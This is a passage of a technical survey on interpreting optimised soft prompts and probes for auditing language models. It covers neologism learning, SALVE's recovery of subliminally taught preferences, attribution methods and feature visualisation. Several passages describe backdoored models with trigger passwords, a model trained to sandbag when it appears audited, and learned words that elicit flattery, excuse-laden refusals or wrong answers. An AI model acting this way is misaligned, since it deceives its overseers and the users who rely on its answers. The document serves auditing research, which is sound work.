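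Readers can't tell from the translator's prose when it has failed. It described the SST-5 prompt, which grades film reviews, as sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". For Subj, it gave the right labels but described the texts as Amazon food reviews. It was also trained only on task descriptions, so it can describe what a prompt is for but not how the model carries out the task, a limit that Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge. Those descriptions didn't cover hidden shortcuts or unexpected side effects, which would interest an auditor most.

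### Three standards for a translation

A translation can read well, match the known task, or produce the soft prompt's effect when used as a text prompt. Meeting one of these standards is only weak evidence that a translation meets the others.

| Method | Reads well | Matches the known task | Works as a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest tokens | Rarely, unless the search was steered towards a text | Not reliably; the text can be unrelated or contradictory | Usually not, with an exception in object detection |
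| Search rewarded for low perplexity | No | No | Partly, with 71% accuracy instead of 81% |
| Garbled substitutes for text prompts | No | Some key words survive | Yes, often on other models too |
| *InSPEcT* | Sometimes | Often names the labels if the layers are right | Unreliably |
| Trained translator | Yes | Names most labels and gives a rough account of other tasks | About as well as the true instructions, far below the soft prompt |

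The third standard, which research on learned words tests by plug-in evaluation, is the hardest to meet by luck, but testing it still requires a control. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* used a model to describe the objects in training images with the soft prompt in place, then condensed the descriptions into one instruction. Without the soft prompt, this instruction scored 12.5 out of 100 for detection accuracy, compared with 10.8 for the object names alone. But the same procedure scored 12.2 when the model generated the descriptions without the soft prompt. The soft prompt that the instruction was meant to translate therefore added only 0.3 points, and scores varied by 20–28% between repeated runs.

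### When an effective probe is unreadable

An auditor who finds a probe that works but cannot be read should not rely on its nearest tokens. A harmful probe can have harmless nearest tokens, and alarming tokens may remain from the probe's initialisation. The auditor should treat other translations as hypotheses. A fair test would choose the method's layers or train its translator using probes with known content for the same model, before applying the method to the unknown probe. Running the same method on random vectors and on a probe for an unrelated task would show how often it produces a convincing but false description.

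The auditor can then give the description to the suspect model and to a control model as an ordinary prompt. If a short description brings out the hidden behaviour only in the suspect model, it provides stronger evidence than the original probe did, because a sentence is much less able to inject the behaviour itself and anyone can check what it contains.

A translation also describes only the probe, which the auditor's target shaped. If the search used examples labelled "positive" and "negative", recovering those words reveals nothing about the model. Content that the auditor did not put in, like the shortcut words in SNLI, is more informative, though it may come from the examples rather than the model.

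If no description works, the probe is still evidence, subject to the same conditions as before, because the fault may be in the translation. When the object-detection researchers moved their soft prompts to a newer Qwen model, the raw vectors did better than their written descriptions on 18 of 20 datasets. Until a description passes these tests, the auditor can report what the probe made the model do, on which inputs and how often, but not what the probe means.

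## Asking a model what a learned vector means

An ordinary soft prompt is not part of a sentence, so a model has few cues to treat it as something it could explain. Neologism learning uses the learned vector as a new word in a sentence. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed the method on the premise that people and models form different concepts. For example, a researcher who finds a part of a network that responds to sentiment and calls it "sentiment" may too readily assume that it matches the human concept. The new words tested in the paper controlled the length and variety of a model's answers.

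In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that a frozen model could often describe in English a new word whose embedding had been learned, although the training examples contained no descriptions of the word. They call this self-verbalization.

### Training a new word

The researchers add one token to a frozen model's vocabulary and start its embedding as a copy of an existing word's, chosen to have nothing to do with the behaviour. They attach a sentence such as "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap, and pair each question with an answer that shows the behaviour. Then they optimise only the new embedding e. In its simple form, the objective is to minimise

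L(e) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, e),

where xᵢ is a question with the added sentence and yᵢ is the example answer. This is the objective of a universal probe with a single vector, except that the vector stands inside a sentence. The model can read the new word but cannot write it.

### Plugging "lack" back in

A model's description of a new word could be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues test it by plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word with its description and measure whether the description causes the same behaviour.

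The researchers first tried this informally on a word trained to get one-sentence answers from Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. When they asked for ten synonyms, Gemma wrote, falsely, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed synonyms including "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". They then dropped the trained word and instead added "Give me a lack answer" to each question. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma replied with little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed about 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2.

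The added sentence alone cannot explain the effect, because asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8. The word also reduced the median answer length from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model that never received the trained vector.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a description that looks odd or unrelated to people but causes the learned behaviour in models. The name may overstate the difference between people and models, because a person asked for a "lack answer" might also leave things out. The experiment did not test how people respond.

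### Seven behaviours

The main experiment trained a separate word for each of seven behaviours. To produce the training examples, a stronger model wrote three answers to each of 700 questions, with instructions such as to flatter the user as much as possible. The tests used 100 other questions. Simple counts measured length and the use of "like", and a Gemini model rated flattery, refusal and wrongness from 1 to 10. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each method closed.

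| Behaviour in the examples | Starting word | Learned word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | −1% (detailed) |
| Very short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 36% (exact) |
| One-sentence answers | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% (statement) |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 2% (solitary) |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 17% (unmatched) |
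| Refusal with an excuse | single | 95% | 76% | 23% (ineffective) |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 13% (small) |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The learned words controlled Gemma well, except for very long answers. These results come from a preference loss, which trains the embedding to make the example answer more probable relative to the model's usual answer to the same question. The simple loss above closed 70% of the gap on average, but did much worse on flattery and the use of "like".

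A word trained in only one sentence also worked less well when that sentence was reworded. Across five of the behaviours, the learned words closed 101% of the gap in the original sentence but 75% in reworded ones. Training for longer on sixteen varied sentences, with a penalty on the size of the embedding, raised the share closed in reworded sentences to 105%.

The synonyms did much less. Their 25% average depends heavily on "statement", and would be 15% without the one-sentence behaviour. Many of the synonyms seem to describe the word the search started from. The vector for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The vector for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap in length, so in the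 plug-in test the learned word gets credit for an effect its starting word already had.

The long descriptions came from a questionnaire of twelve questions, each of which prompted Gemma for synonyms, a description of its answers or their tone, or an instruction that would cause the behaviour. Gemini-2.5-Flash then read Gemma's replies, along with replies to nearly the same questions without the new word, and condensed them into one instruction.

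This procedure mixes self-description with observation of Gemma's behaviour, because every question also asked for an answer in the style of the new word, and the replies often displayed the behaviour. In one reply, Gemma wrongly described its flattering answers as "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking". In another, it called the questioner "a brilliant and insightful person". Gemini could have recognised flattery from the compliments even without a correct description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where the replies were full of the word but described a focus on single, isolated thoughts.

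All seven behaviours have an obvious English name, which made the descriptions easy to judge. The method can also train words for behaviours that have no such name. One word was trained to produce answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. It succeeded on 67% of questions, compared with 28% for five worked examples in the prompt. The plug-in scores do not cover that word, although a description would help most for a behaviour without a name.

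### The same behaviour with and without a sentence

A blog post from April 2026, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, tests whether placing a learned vector in a sentence makes it describable. Its author, Maher, trained soft prompts of four vectors on Gemma 3 4B to reproduce the effect of a known instruction. One version came before the user's message, as usual. The other, which Maher calls contextualised, filled the gap in a short frame that varied during training between "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___.", "You should ___." and the gap alone.

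The post measures how far the soft prompt's effect is from the instruction's by KL divergence, the distance that Melamed and colleagues used to compare text prompts. The share of the behavioural difference closed is

1 − KL(with soft prompt) / KL(without soft prompt).

If the divergence fell from 0.50 to 0.015, for example, the soft prompt would have closed 97% of the difference.

Maher also compared the model's internal features, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it. The last column of the table shows how many of the features active in a middle layer under the original instruction or intervention were also active under each soft prompt.

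| Target | Difference closed, without → with frame | Descriptions without a frame | Descriptions with a frame | Features shared, without → with frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 97% → 99% | Confused, such as "Rewrite." | "Be concise." | 5 → 36 of 532 |
| Answer in Spanish | Not reported | Written in Spanish | "Please respond in Spanish." | 10 → 27 of 210 |
| Speak as a literary narrator | 76% → 66% | Confused and in the narrator's style | "Emulate J.G. Ballard." | 21 → 73 of 3,579 |

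For the concise target, the two soft prompts had nearly the same effect on the output, but only the one with a frame led to a clear description. The Spanish result suggests that the frame let the model refer to the instruction without carrying it out. Without a frame, the vectors changed the language of everything the model wrote, including its description of them.

The literary narrator came from a steering vector, so there was no original instruction to recover. With the frame, the model's answers included the novelist J. G. Ballard, a "dark, brooding" narrator and two characters that the model seems to have made up. The framed prompt also reproduced less of the behaviour than the unframed one, so making a learned prompt easier to describe may weaken its control over the model.

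The feature counts give weaker support than the descriptions. Even with a frame, the concise prompt shared only 7% of the instruction's features, although these included ones labelled conciseness and brevity. For the narrator, the unframed prompt activated 21 features, all of which the steering vector also activated. The framed prompt activated 92, 73 of which the vector also activated. The framed prompt's overlap is therefore larger partly because it activated more features.

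The study is preliminary, as acknowledged in the post, and covers three targets on one small model. The framed vectors also differed from the others in two ways at once, having both a grammatical role and a varied context. Gemma could describe several of the words that Hewitt and colleagues trained in a single sentence, which suggests that a varied context is not essential.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also finds that context matters. When asked directly about a learned vector, the model usually treated it as the blank space from which the vector's training had started. In a separate test on simple arithmetic, the model could often describe a soft prompt exactly, but only if the question preserved the context in which the prompt had been trained. An auditor who asks about a vector in isolation may therefore get a description of its starting point.

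### Describing what a dataset teaches

In subliminal learning, people cannot see what the training examples have in common. For example, a teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers may come to prefer cats, although the lists never mention them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, published in September 2026, tries to recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers alone.

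Its method, SALVE, first optimises a soft prompt of 128 vectors to make the numbers probable. The vectors replace the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. SALVE then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. Because the model often gives a generic answer, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of twelve rounds, it keeps the four best drafts, samples sixteen next sentences for each, and scores every new draft by its loss on 256 training examples, which makes a plug-in test part of the search.

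On numbers from Qwen2.5-7B, SALVE recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that searched for text without asking the model to describe a soft prompt never named it in 20 runs each, though several of them worked when the hidden instruction was visible in the data, such as using only the digits 6 and 7. A simpler version of SALVE that sampled many complete descriptions and kept the best also succeeded in 18 runs, so the description step seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search. SALVE used no "Be ___" frame, so putting the soft prompt where the model normally finds instructions may be enough.

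The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the right prompt to score best. Let s\* be the teacher's instruction and s a candidate. The expected loss is

L(s) = E[H(p(· | x, s\*))] + E[KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s))],

averaged over questions x. The entropy H does not depend on s, and the divergence is never negative, so no candidate can beat s\*. The minimum is also unique, because under mild conditions two different prompts almost never give a model exactly the same output distribution.

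The proof assumes unlimited data, the same model throughout, and answers sampled from the full distribution without filtering. The experiments used 10,000 filtered answers, often sampled from a restricted distribution. More importantly, knowing that the exact minimum is unique doesn't help much in judging prompts that only come close to it. In the animal experiments, the average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's own system prompt. SALVE reached 0.437, closing 76% of the gap. Another method, GBDA, closed 63% of the gap with gibberish that named no animal.

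On a different task, the model named the teacher's animal as its favourite 88% of the time with SALVE's prompts, compared with 9% with GBDA's gibberish and 4% with no prompt. A plug-in test is thus much more informative when it measures behaviour that the search did not optimise.

Fluent descriptions can also be wrong. LARGO is an earlier method that also asks the model to describe a soft prompt. Its best-scoring prompt for the owl data expressed admiration for cats. SALVE did much worse when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction, naming the animal in 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, one of its drafts named the animal, but it selected a different draft with a lower loss.

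SALVE also worked on real preference data, from which researchers had selected examples that subtly encourage flattery or malice. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs recovered a revealing prompt. Randomly selected data almost always produced generic prompts, which is a useful check against false alarms. Even so, one prompt about flattery included a warning that the speaker was "very judgmental about carbs", although nothing in the selection instruction concerned food.

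### What a successful plug-in test proves

A description that scores 100% makes the model show as much of the measured behaviour, on the test questions, as the training examples do. This is good evidence that the description does more than sound plausible, but it can still be incomplete. For wrong answers, the training examples contained factual mistakes and fatally flawed reasoning, whereas the description told Gemma to answer with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Gemini rated the resulting answers 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, above the training examples' 7.6, which gave the description a score of 127%. An auditor would care greatly whether a model tells convincing falsehoods or writes nonsense, but a score for wrongness alone does not distinguish them. Comparing the probabilities of whole answers, as Maher did for soft prompts, would be a stricter test.

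More than one description can also succeed. "Statement", "lack" and "text" each closed at least 60% of the gap for one-sentence answers, though they have little in common. The learned vector could be related to all of them or to none.

Similar behaviour also does not show that the description gives the reason for the original output. Faithfulness tests for attribution address the same problem. In Maher's narrator experiment, the steering vector's most active features concerned tone, and neither soft prompt activated any of them. The framed prompt activated a feature for literary self-reference that the steering vector did not. "Emulate J.G. Ballard" may therefore describe the soft prompt better than the steering vector it was trained to imitate. The post compares its descriptions with the targets but reports no plug-in scores for the descriptions.

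The test also cannot show that the model examined the vector, because a model may infer a description from its own earlier output. The object-detection study controlled for this by also having the model describe the images without the vector. The learned prompt produced a small average gain, but it helped on ten datasets and hurt on the other ten. Further controls would replace the description with the starting word, unrelated words and descriptions of other learned words. If these score nearly as well, the description gives little information about the vector under test.

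As with other translated probes, the auditor's examples shape the description, so a word trained on flattery doesn't reveal a hidden tendency to flatter. The word "lack" also shortened Gemini's answers, so its effect is not unique to Gemma. The method is more promising when the auditor doesn't know what the examples have in common. An auditor could train a word or soft prompt on a clean model to imitate a suspect model's answers, then ask the clean model to describe that word or prompt. The description would probably capture only the most prominent difference between the two models, because a single prompt can express much less than a change to the weights.

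## How optimised probes relate to attribution tools

A search over input embeddings starts with a chosen output and looks for an input that would produce it. Attribution tools take an existing input and output and score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. If a model refuses a request, attribution can suggest which words led to the refusal, while a search can find an input that would have made the model comply. Either result may reveal little about the other.

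Even so, both methods often use the same gradient. In the toy model that chooses between "thanks" and "danke", "danke" scores h₂ and "thanks" scores 2h₁, so "danke" leads by h₂ − 2h₁. With the input words "please" and "now", the lead is −1, and its gradient with respect to either input vector is (−2, 1). Attribution multiplies this gradient by the vectors already in the input, (1, 0) for "please" and (0, 1) for "now", which gives "please" an attribution score of −2 and "now" a score of 1. The search added a multiple of the gradient to the vector for "now" and arrived at (−0.73, 1.37). The attribution scores show that "please" was lowering the lead of "danke", which the optimised vector doesn't show, but only the search supplies an input that makes "danke" likely.

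### Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients

The scores in the toy example come from a method called input-times-gradient. For an output F(x), the score of the i-th entry of the input is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ,

where x′ is the baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image as the baseline for image models and an embedding of zeros for text models. The toy example used zeros. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding's entries.

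The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of x, so this method can give a score of zero to an input that made all the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Moving from the baseline 0 to the input 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the score is 2 × 0 = 0.

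Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The slope of f is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0) because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the parts add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

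A search for f = 1 instead returns one of many correct solutions, since every x of 1 or more works. The starting point and step size determine which one it finds. For example, a search that starts at 0 and moves up in steps of 0.3 stops at 1.2. The flat stretch that makes input-times-gradient misleading can also prevent a search from finding a solution. If the goal were f = 0 and the search started at 2, x would never move because the gradient there is zero, even though x = 0 is a solution.

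Integrated gradients depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the score of x = 2 would be 0, because f is already 1 at 1.5. With several inputs, how a method divides the credit among them is also partly a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while an older rule from economics gives each number half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Several proofs start from different sets of axioms and conclude that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

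### What complete scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score does not reliably mean that increasing a feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero does not reliably mean that the feature doesn't matter, though people often read scores this way. For example, three functions of a single number x that all go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2 must get the same score from every complete method.

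| Function | Complete score at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

The score alone does not show whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The theorem extends this to many features under four conditions. The attribution method must be complete. It must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the popular method SHAP meet both of these conditions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. Finally, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave as specified near x and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy.

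Now suppose that a user relies on the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly when one or the other hypothesis is true. Under the four conditions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof constructs a model with any desired behaviour near x, then changes its behaviour farther away, near the baseline, to give the score any desired value.

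A worst-case result leaves open whether the scores work on the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output depended on the feature at all. Methods that examine only inputs near x, including the plain gradient, could do better on simple tabular data but were no better than guessing on images. The plain gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes. None of these experiments used language models.

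Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the question precisely and evaluating the model many times. For example, to learn whether a word causes a refusal, they can replace it with many alternatives and count how often the refusal disappears. An embedding search also evaluates the model many times, and a single forward pass confirms whether the input it finds produces the target. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine a successful search, but success proves only that an input with the desired effect exists, not how the model responds to ordinary changes in the original input.

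### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Attribution can also be an optimisation problem. In mask learning, researchers use gradient descent to find a set of components that is enough to preserve a behaviour. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) derive an exact connection between one such method and the gradient formulas above.

The method needs pairs of inputs that call for different outputs, such as "The keys on the table", which "are" should follow, and "The key on the table", which "is" should follow. It gives every internal component H, such as an attention head, a mask value α_H between 0 and 1. While the model processes the first input, the component's activation becomes

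α_H · (its own value) + (1 − α_H) · (its value on the second input).

Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of components N.
2. Turn the components' scores s_H into mask values α_H = σ(s_H + c), where σ is the logistic function and c is whatever number makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with the mask and compute the loss on the correct output for the first input.
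4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Because the budget keeps changing, training produces a single ranking that has to work for small and large sets of components alike.

The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to a score:

∂ℓ/∂s_H = σ′_H · (G_H − Ḡ).

Here G_H is the input-times-gradient effect of component H in the partly masked model, Ḡ is a weighted average of these effects over all components, and σ′_H is the slope of the logistic function. Subtracting the average centres the effects. For example, if keeping three equally weighted components lowers the loss by 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the average is 0.4, so their scores move in proportion to 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. Adding a constant to every score leaves the mask unchanged, so only differences between scores matter.

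Integrated gradients comes from averaging over the random budget. All scores start at zero, so at the first step every mask value is t = k/N, and the whole model is a fraction t of the way from the second input's activations to the first's. Drawing k at random therefore amounts to drawing a random point on the path between the two runs. At that point σ′_H = t(1 − t). After one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the expected score is

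−(η/6) · (IG_H − average IG),

apart from an error of order 1/N. IG_H is the integrated gradient of the loss for component H, with each point on the path weighted by 6t(1 − t). This weight is 1.5 halfway along the path and zero at both ends. A different way of drawing the budget would make the weight constant. The result covers only the first step, after which the mask values differ and the scores can move away from integrated gradients.

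Further training seems to help a great deal. On the circuit-localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods identify the components behind a behaviour, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 and the next best method scored 1.95. The metric measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the top-ranked components keep their own activations. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this metric has no upper limit and mostly reflects performance with large sets of components. On a second metric that rewards small sets, integrated gradients did slightly better in some settings. They also applied Matryoshka Attribution to weights and traced refusals to a small share of the changes made by fine-tuning.

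The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this method, because its scores are neither complete nor linear. More importantly, Arora and colleagues optimise directly for the task of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The ranking could still be wrong, because a mask over a very large number of neurons could fit peculiarities of its training pairs. Reassuringly, rankings learned on one task often worked on related ones. For instance, the same two attention heads ranked highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months.

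Matryoshka Attribution runs gradient descent through a frozen model, as a soft prompt search does, but it optimises masks on internal components instead of input vectors. Each mask value can only blend two activations, whereas the entries of a soft prompt can take any value, so a mask has much less freedom to inject an answer.

Unlike the results of an embedding search, a mask can differ between two models that compute exactly the same function, because it depends on how each model is built. Such models have the same gradients with respect to the input everywhere, so an embedding search with the same starting point will find the same vectors in both. In the sandbagging contest, Yew was a copy of the reference model with added layers that did nothing. Running the same embedding search on both models would have given the same results, apart from rounding errors, and might have prevented the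 blue team's false alarm.

### Randomisation tests

An attribution can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter for a classification. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighted areas changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its highlighted areas with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

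The plain gradient changed in both tests, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which preserves the shape of the image whatever the gradient is. Someone judging the map by eye would therefore have missed the change in the scores.

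Whether a method passes also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The tests are therefore better for finding a problem in a particular setting than for ranking methods in general.

Several of these checks have counterparts for optimised probes:

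| Check on attribution | Counterpart for an optimised probe |
|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | Repeat the search on a model with some or all of its weights randomised |
| Train on shuffled labels | Repeat the search on a model trained on shuffled facts |
| Compare the map with an edge detector's | Compare the probe's description with its starting text |
| Check that the scores add up | None, because a probe doesn't divide up an output |
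| Change the input and run the model again | Test the probe on new inputs, with and without each of its vectors |

Randomising the weights would have revealed the problem with the coin-flip predictors of Genewein and colleagues, where soft prompts worked even on untrained networks. It is a weak check for most behaviour in language, because a probe passes if it fails to produce the behaviour in the randomised network, and a network with random weights can't write a sentence.

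Shuffled facts would be more informative in an audit of unlearning. Researchers could train one model on the true professions of invented people and another on the same professions assigned to the wrong people. An answer-free search should bring out the true professions in the first model and the wrong ones in the second. If it brought out the true ones in both, the answers would have to come from clues in the questions or from the search itself. This test would complement the random-target controls, which change the search's target instead of what the model learned.

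The edge detector has a close parallel in neologism learning, where descriptions of a new word often seemed to reflect the word the search started from rather than what it found.

### When explanations and adversarial examples determine each other

For simple models, there is an exact relationship between explaining an output and finding an input that changes it. An explanation here is stricter than a list of scores. It is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive set is a smallest set of features that can change the output when they vary and all the others stay fixed.

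Take a spam filter that blocks a message if it contains "free" and either "prize" or "winner", and a message that contains all three words. The block has two explanations, {free, prize} and {free, winner}, since either pair is enough to trigger it. It also has two contrastive sets, {free} and {prize, winner}, since removing all the words in either set lets the message through.

Every explanation shares at least one word with every contrastive set. Otherwise, the output could change while the explanation's words stayed fixed, and the explanation would not guarantee the output. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) states that the explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive set, and that the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every explanation. In the example, the minimal sets that overlap with both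 {free} and {prize, winner} are {free, prize} and {free, winner}, which are the two explanations.

Contrastive sets correspond to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change a model's output. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that an adversarial example that alters a given number of features exists exactly when changing that many features can change the output. Ignatiev and colleagues published an early form of this duality in 2019. According to the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), it relates counterexamples to global explanations, which hold for every input rather than a particular one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a version that limits how far the input may move. In that version, an explanation is a minimal reason why no adversarial example exists within the allowed distance.

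In principle, a complete list of adversarial changes would therefore yield every explanation. No such list is available for a large language model. A gradient search finds one example at a time, and that example may change more features than necessary. The result also doesn't apply to gradient scores such as integrated gradients, which guarantee nothing about the output when other features change.

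A single adversarial example can still refute an explanation. If attribution suggests that three words are enough to cause a refusal, a researcher can hold those words fixed and search for a change to the rest of the prompt that removes the refusal. Finding one proves that the three words were not enough. If the search used free vectors rather than real tokens, though, the three words may still be enough whenever the rest of the prompt is text.

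### Searching for what activates a component

Feature visualisation combines the two approaches. It aims to explain a component inside the model, but does so by searching for an input that strongly activates that component. In image models, such searches have produced recognisable pictures of stripes and textures. Results for language models have been less clear.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) used a continuous search to find inputs that strongly activate each of 924 neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Each input could be any weighted mixture of the vocabulary instead of a single word. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word. They were also unlike any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest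 one, which is lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

These results suggest that single neurons don't stand for words, but Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the searches may instead have ended in meaningless regions of the embedding space. They therefore also tested groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they chose the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, then optimised an input for the whole group. The word nearest to the optimised input was never the original when the group had ten neurons, but it was in 67% of cases when the group had 250. The test is partly circular because the word determined the choice of neurons, but it shows that a continuous search can recover a real word if the target is specific enough.

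Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, search over real tokens instead, because rounding optimised embeddings to tokens had lost most of the activation in earlier work. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It maintains several prompts at once, each with a different balance between activating the component and being predictable text. One neuron in the open model Pythia-12B responded to phrases like "for example", to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple", which would be hard to find by scanning a dataset. However, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, and below about 5 the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, so a single unsuccessful run could easily have led to the wrong description.

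Thompson and colleagues also used attribution to identify which parts of the prompts found by their search mattered to the activation. They replaced each token with 32 alternatives and recorded how far the activation fell. This showed that a neuron in an early layer depended on the last few tokens, while a neuron in a later layer depended on earlier context.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks for comparing searches of this kind, 205 of which target a sparse-autoencoder feature. Among reasonably fluent outputs, EPO activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's prompts did in 97.3% of comparisons. A variant that periodically has a second model rewrite the less important tokens beat ordinary EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%.

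Another 500 tasks involve changing one sentence of a story so that a different word becomes likely later. Some solutions satisfied the objective in an unintended way. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", in the sense of hasty. EPO produced text about shingles and fever, which made the word likely in its medical sense instead.

The tasks with backdoored models are the most relevant to safety. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered passwords of two or three tokens, probably because getting part of a password right brings no reward. EPO's success depended heavily on the choice of target. Graham and colleagues also tested a model trained to underperform when it appeared to be under audit. They trained a linear probe to recognise activations caused by the trigger, and used the probe's direction as the target. EPO then produced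 prompts that caused the underperformance nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a real auditor would not have.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) improves the search. It builds starting prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and refines several groups of prompts separately so that one early success does not displace the others. On 486 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, it produced a stronger activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84.0%.

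The two papers rank the older methods differently. EPO beat Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 92.4% of features in ContextBench but lost on 63.2% in the experiments of Cardoso and colleagues. Different evaluation rules probably explain this. ContextBench counts only outputs within a certain range of fluency, which excludes most of Greedy Coordinate Gradient's outputs. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and gave Greedy Coordinate Gradient six independent attempts.

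They also question whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Three people rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient didn't noticeably improve the ratings, but prompts with higher activations were clearly easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65). This suggests that a garbled prompt may still be informative to an auditor if its effect is strong enough.

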